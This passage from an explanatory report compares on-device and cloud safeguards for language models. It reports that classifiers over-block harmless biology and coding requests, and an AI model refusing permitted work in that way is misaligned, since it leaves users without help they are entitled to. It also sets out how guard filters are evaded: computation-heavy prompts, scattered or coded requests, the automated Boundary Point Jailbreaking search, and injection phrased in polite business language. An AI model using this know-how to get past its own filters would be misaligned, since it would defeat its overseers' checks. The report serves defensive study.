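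The ratio also doesn't account for how much of the computation must happen in sequence. A time-lock puzzle requires many consecutive steps, whereas a language model does much of its arithmetic in parallel. A small classifier runs through its layers once to classify an input, but the main model runs through its layers again for every token it generates, so it can do a much longer calculation by writing out the intermediate steps.

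An app can narrow this gap by limiting how much the model writes. At Gemini Nano's speed, 2,000 tokens of working would take about three minutes, and the phone's owner might wait that long for forbidden content. An app that limits a summary to 500 tokens would stop the calculation after about 45 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that the gap also matters outside the proof. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues tested 14 guard models in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025, USENIX Security 2026). Only one caught every prompt that took a lot of computation to interpret, and it took up to about 70 times as long as fast classifiers. That guard has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone.

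However, this kind of attack works only if the main model can interpret the prompt, and a small model may not be able to. Suppose a prompt takes 200 steps to work out, and one mistake ruins the result. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed in about 82% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in only about 13%. A phone's model might therefore be safe from some prompts that take many steps because it is not capable enough to follow them.

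Neither Ball and colleagues nor Fairoze and colleagues tested this with a main model small enough for a phone. The closest evidence comes from two guards that Fairoze and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both missed the computationally demanding prompts even when they could write out their reasoning first. Models of this size may be unable to do the required computation, or these guards may have written too little reasoning to do it. The larger one wrote an average of 171 tokens, compared with about 2,400 for the guard that succeeded. Guards are also trained to classify text, so a chat model of the same size might behave differently.

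Whether the gap makes on-device models vulnerable in practice is therefore an open question. Researchers could test small models using only harmless tasks, adding more and more steps and recording where the main model still succeeds but the filter fails. The answer could change with each new main model, because a more capable one may interpret prompts that its predecessor could not. Developers who upgrade the main model but keep the old filter could widen the gap without noticing.

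The theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model, so vendors could instead use a classifier that reads the main model's activations, such as GUARD-SLM. But if the model works out a hidden request only while generating its response, the classifier would have to keep checking during generation, which GUARD-SLM does not do.

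## Comparing the device with cloud safeguards

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a classifier in the cloud that keeps checking while the model generates a response. The classifier is part of Constitutional Classifiers, one of the few cloud safeguards with detailed published tests. Parts of this system could also run on a phone, but others need things that only a provider has, such as accounts it can suspend and a record of all users' requests.

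### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version of the system, which is meant to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

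A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and answers that fall under each rule. Anthropic makes more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and putting them into known kinds of jailbreak, and it adds harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

The first system had two classifiers. One checked the prompt. The other gave the answer a new score after every token, predicting whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, and cut it off if the score passed a threshold. Users could therefore watch the answer appear as usual. (In one early test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A phone app that displays text as the model writes it could have the same fault.)

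A version designed to block chemical weapons requests refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It used 23.7% more computation than the model alone and raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 405 invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, and the cost figures come from the later version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject.

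### Checking the prompt and answer together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model answer in coded terms so that the output classifier missed the answer. In the homework app, a pupil might get the model to write out a solution as if it were a shopping list. A filter can recognise the list as a solution only if it also receives the pupil's request.

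*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. The new classifier also used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check the answers. The researchers did not have to train a classifier specially for this, because their input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too.

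### A cheap first check for everything

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks every exchange and sends those that look suspicious to the larger classifier. Because the smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, and passes on about 10% of exchanges. If a check by the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost of an exchange is

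1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute, even though its classifier uses less compute than the second stage's. In the final system, the researchers replaced it with a probe that scores activations Claude has already computed. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the average compute falls to about 0.055. This is roughly one-eighth of the previous figure, which agrees with the saving the researchers measured.

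The probe scores every token and averages the scores over recent ones, so a single odd word doesn't end an answer. When it passes an exchange on, the system combines both classifiers' raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give 0.65, so a strong warning from the probe can outweigh a mild "safe" from the classifier. The combination did better than either part alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe's scores were also less similar to the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were to each other, which would explain why combining the probe with the classifier helps.

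### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Added computation (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
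|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two joint classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then joint classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's saving in computation is much more certain than its gain in security. It has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four, with a 12% chance of one or none. Attackers also spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions, but at the old system's rate they would have found only about one. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards between tests.

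In its summary, Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the final version reduced refusals by about a third relative to the rebuilt one. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final version.

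Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Later attacks on cloud models

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's deployed classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker needed to know only whether the filter had blocked each attempt. Against Anthropic's system, the search took 660,000 queries and cost about $330, though developing the method had taken months. Both companies have since added measures against the attack, but in May 2026 *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that it still evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

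UK AISI ran the attack from accounts that were exempt from suspension. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will stop this kind of attack, and advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Other cloud models are much easier to break. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues, most of them from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested four of these models in July 2026. They used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

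A static test found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though both might still fail against an attacker who adapts. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These two results show, as Model Armor's did, that a safeguard running on a server can still be weak.

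### Why the results cannot be set beside LiteLMGuard's

LiteLMGuard's 94% and Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries measure different things. LiteLMGuard blocked 94% of 170 fixed requests. Anthropic's figure is the number of successful methods divided by all the queries people sent while looking for them. An attacker may send thousands of failed drafts before finding a method that works and can then reuse it, so the figure doesn't mean that only one harmful request in 198,000 gets an answer.

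Anthropic's tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which developers have made an unusual effort to guard against. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. LiteLMGuard's test requests covered many kinds of harm. Neither set of tests covered indirect prompt injection.

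The narrow subject also helps keep refusals low, since few ordinary requests touch on it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it chose to block almost all biology questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter then blocked users when they asked about symptoms or laboratory results. Cybersecurity classifiers have caused similar problems. Those for the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic still expected them to block some harmless work. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a general filter would refuse requests, in the cloud or on a phone.

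### What a phone could borrow

A developer could make training data the way Anthropic did. For the homework app, the rules might allow hints and worked examples but block full solutions to set exercises. A language model could then write thousands of prompts and answers for each rule. This doesn't require access to users' conversations, and Anthropic didn't use any for its harmless examples.

An app can check the prompt and answer together without a server, because it has both texts. Anthropic's experience suggests that a guard trained only on prompts might be able to check both without retraining. But Anthropic's guard was a far larger model than a phone could run, so a developer would have to test whether a small one can do the same.

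A device can also use two stages, though this saves less. On a phone, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict. If a quick first check passed on 5.5% of prompts, the guard would add less than 0.14 seconds to the average prompt. It would still take up 440 MB, however rarely it ran. The app could load it from storage only when needed, but the wait would then be longer. The first check must also use very little compute. In Chen's tests, the two-stage combination was slower than the larger model alone.

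A probe suits a phone best because it takes up little space. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that a probe of the same type as Anthropic's has about 100,000 weights for a 7-billion-parameter main model, less than one-hundredth of LiteLMGuard's size. However, a probe can only use the information that the main model extracts from the text, and small models extract less.

Wu and Wei measured this with 20 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one of each label, the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones. With a million labelled examples, the error was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 for the largest. The results for that family fit the formula

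error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.12, about twice the error at 72 billion.

Probes on small models also need more labelled examples. To halve the gap between guessing and its lowest error, a probe needed about 8,200 examples on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. With only a few thousand examples, a simpler probe that uses one layer and the last token often did better than Anthropic's design, which uses every layer and every token.

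The same pattern held for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, though the numbers differed. These numbers may be too pessimistic for everyday use, because Wu and Wei deliberately made the task hard by using pairs of texts that differed in only a few words. Their injection task was also to detect whether a hidden request was harmful, not whether the text contained one, so the results don't show whether a probe on a phone would notice the sentence about the frying pan.

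### What depends on the server

The clearest difference is that a cloud provider can notice and limit repeated attempts, while no provider sees attempts made on a device. At LiteLMGuard's speed, one phone could check 660,000 prompts, the number UK AISI's attack needed, in about 25 hours.

An app could lock itself for an hour after 20 blocked prompts. This might discourage the pupil, but it wouldn't affect someone who copied the filter's files and ran them in another program.

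Unlike the developer of an on-device model, a cloud provider also has usage records that it can check for past attacks. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among the layers around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and invites security researchers to report jailbreaks. After one researcher claimed to have broken the model's safeguards in June 2026, the company checked recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content that way, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek.

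Cloud safeguards are also quicker to repair. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By the time access returned on 1 July, the company had retrained a classifier to block a reported jailbreak. The new classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. It also flagged more harmless coding requests.

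Anthropic later loosened its biology filter just as centrally. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests that the filter diverted by about 85% in its own tests. (Diverted requests go to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. Few phones have room for a second model to fall back on.)

Apple took months to fix the weakness that RSAC found, and the fix reached users through an operating system update. Vendors could shorten the wait by updating the filter separately from the operating system, much as Chrome downloads its safety model separately from the main one. They still couldn't fix a phone that stays offline, or withdraw open weights that people have already saved. This independence from the vendor can also benefit users, since a model on their own phone would have kept working during the suspension in June.

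All these measures rely on the provider receiving people's prompts, and looking for patterns or past misuse also means keeping some record of them.

| | Anthropic's cloud system | Typical filter on a device | Can the device match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter size | A probe and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 15 million to 2 billion parameters | The probe can move, with more errors on a small model. The large classifier cannot. |
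| Training data | Examples generated from written rules, then trials on real traffic | Generated examples or public collections | Yes for the examples, no for the traffic |
| View of the answer | Checks prompt and answer together as the model writes | Often checks only the prompt | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Repeated attempts | The provider can count and limit them | Unlimited for anyone with the filter's files | Only against casual users |
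| Account suspension | Possible | No account to suspend | No |
| Speed of repair | Weeks, for all users at once | Months in Apple's case, and users must install the update | Partly, with separate filter updates |
| Privacy | The provider receives every prompt | Text can stay on the device | The device has the advantage |

### Splitting the checks between browser and cloud

A hybrid system keeps some checks on the device and sends the rest to a server. Lan and Kaul built one at eBay for AI agents that operate a web browser (*The Cognitive Firewall*, 2026).

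Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the recipe page. A check in the browser first looks for text that the page hides from human readers, for instance by making it transparent or shrinking it to zero size. If the check finds any, it blocks the page, and nothing leaves the computer. Otherwise, the browser removes the page's formatting code and sends the text to a server, where a language model looks for attempts to manipulate the agent and plans what the agent should do. Ordinary code in the browser then checks each planned action. It blocks requests to websites not on an approved list, and if the user only asked for information, it blocks anything that would change data.

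Lan and Kaul tested the system on 1,000 samples, about 680 of them attacks.

| Checks running | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Hidden-text check in the browser | 86.9% |
| Hidden-text check and cloud model | 39.2% |
| Both, plus the check on actions | 0.88% |

Local defences missed 86.9% of all attacks in the test. The abstract incorrectly gives this figure for "semantic" attacks alone, which try to persuade the model. About 240 attacks used hidden text, but the hidden-text check blocked only 89 attacks, so it missed most of those it was designed to catch.

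Lan and Kaul conclude that small on-device models are unreliable at judging meaning. Their design uses Gemini Nano to check each piece of text, but the browser's check took only 0.06 milliseconds on average. A Pixel 9 Pro needs about 2 milliseconds to process a single token with Gemini Nano, and even a fast laptop could hardly process a page in 0.06 milliseconds. The measurements therefore probably cover only the rules about hidden text, in which case they don't show what a small model can detect.

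The check on actions did the most to reduce the success rate from 39.2% to 0.88%, and it runs on the user's own computer. This fits the results for defences such as CapLite, which also limit actions with ordinary code. The study did not test the two browser checks without the cloud model's security check. Some of the 323 attacks that the cloud model caught might have failed at the last step anyway, and a developer who wants to keep everything on the device would need to know how many.

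The researchers also tried 300 attacks designed to evade the system. The hidden-text check stopped none of them, but only two (0.67%) got past all three layers. Both put a harmful instruction into polite business language, which led the system to treat the task as one that could change data. The 300 attacks followed three strategies fixed in advance, and an automated search like the one Nasr and colleagues used would probably find more that work.

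The complete system wrongly blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, mainly because its list of approved websites was too rigid. It took about half a second on average and needed a server connection for every page that passed the first check.

The main drawback of this design is the loss of privacy. Only pages that the first check blocks stay on the computer. Nearly all the pages a person visits are harmless, so the server receives the text of nearly everything the agent works on. If the e-mail assistant used this design, it would send the server almost every message in the inbox. For their tests, Lan and Kaul ran the server's model on hardware they controlled, to imitate a company's private cloud. That arrangement may suit an employer whose own server already holds the e-mail, but it wouldn't suit someone who chose a local model to keep their messages on their own computer.

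Calls to the cloud would also fall by less than the 13.1% that Lan and Kaul report, because that figure is the share of attacks that the browser blocked. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, the browser would prevent about one call in 7,600.

A more private hybrid would send only the text a local filter found suspicious, as Anthropic's probe passes on only some exchanges, and would ask the user first. If the local filter flagged 5.5% of prompts, someone who sends 30 a day would be asked to share about a dozen a week. The server could correct false alarms but would never receive the attacks the local filter missed. Filters for harmful topics also tend to flag questions about crime, illness and self-harm, which are among those people would least like to share.
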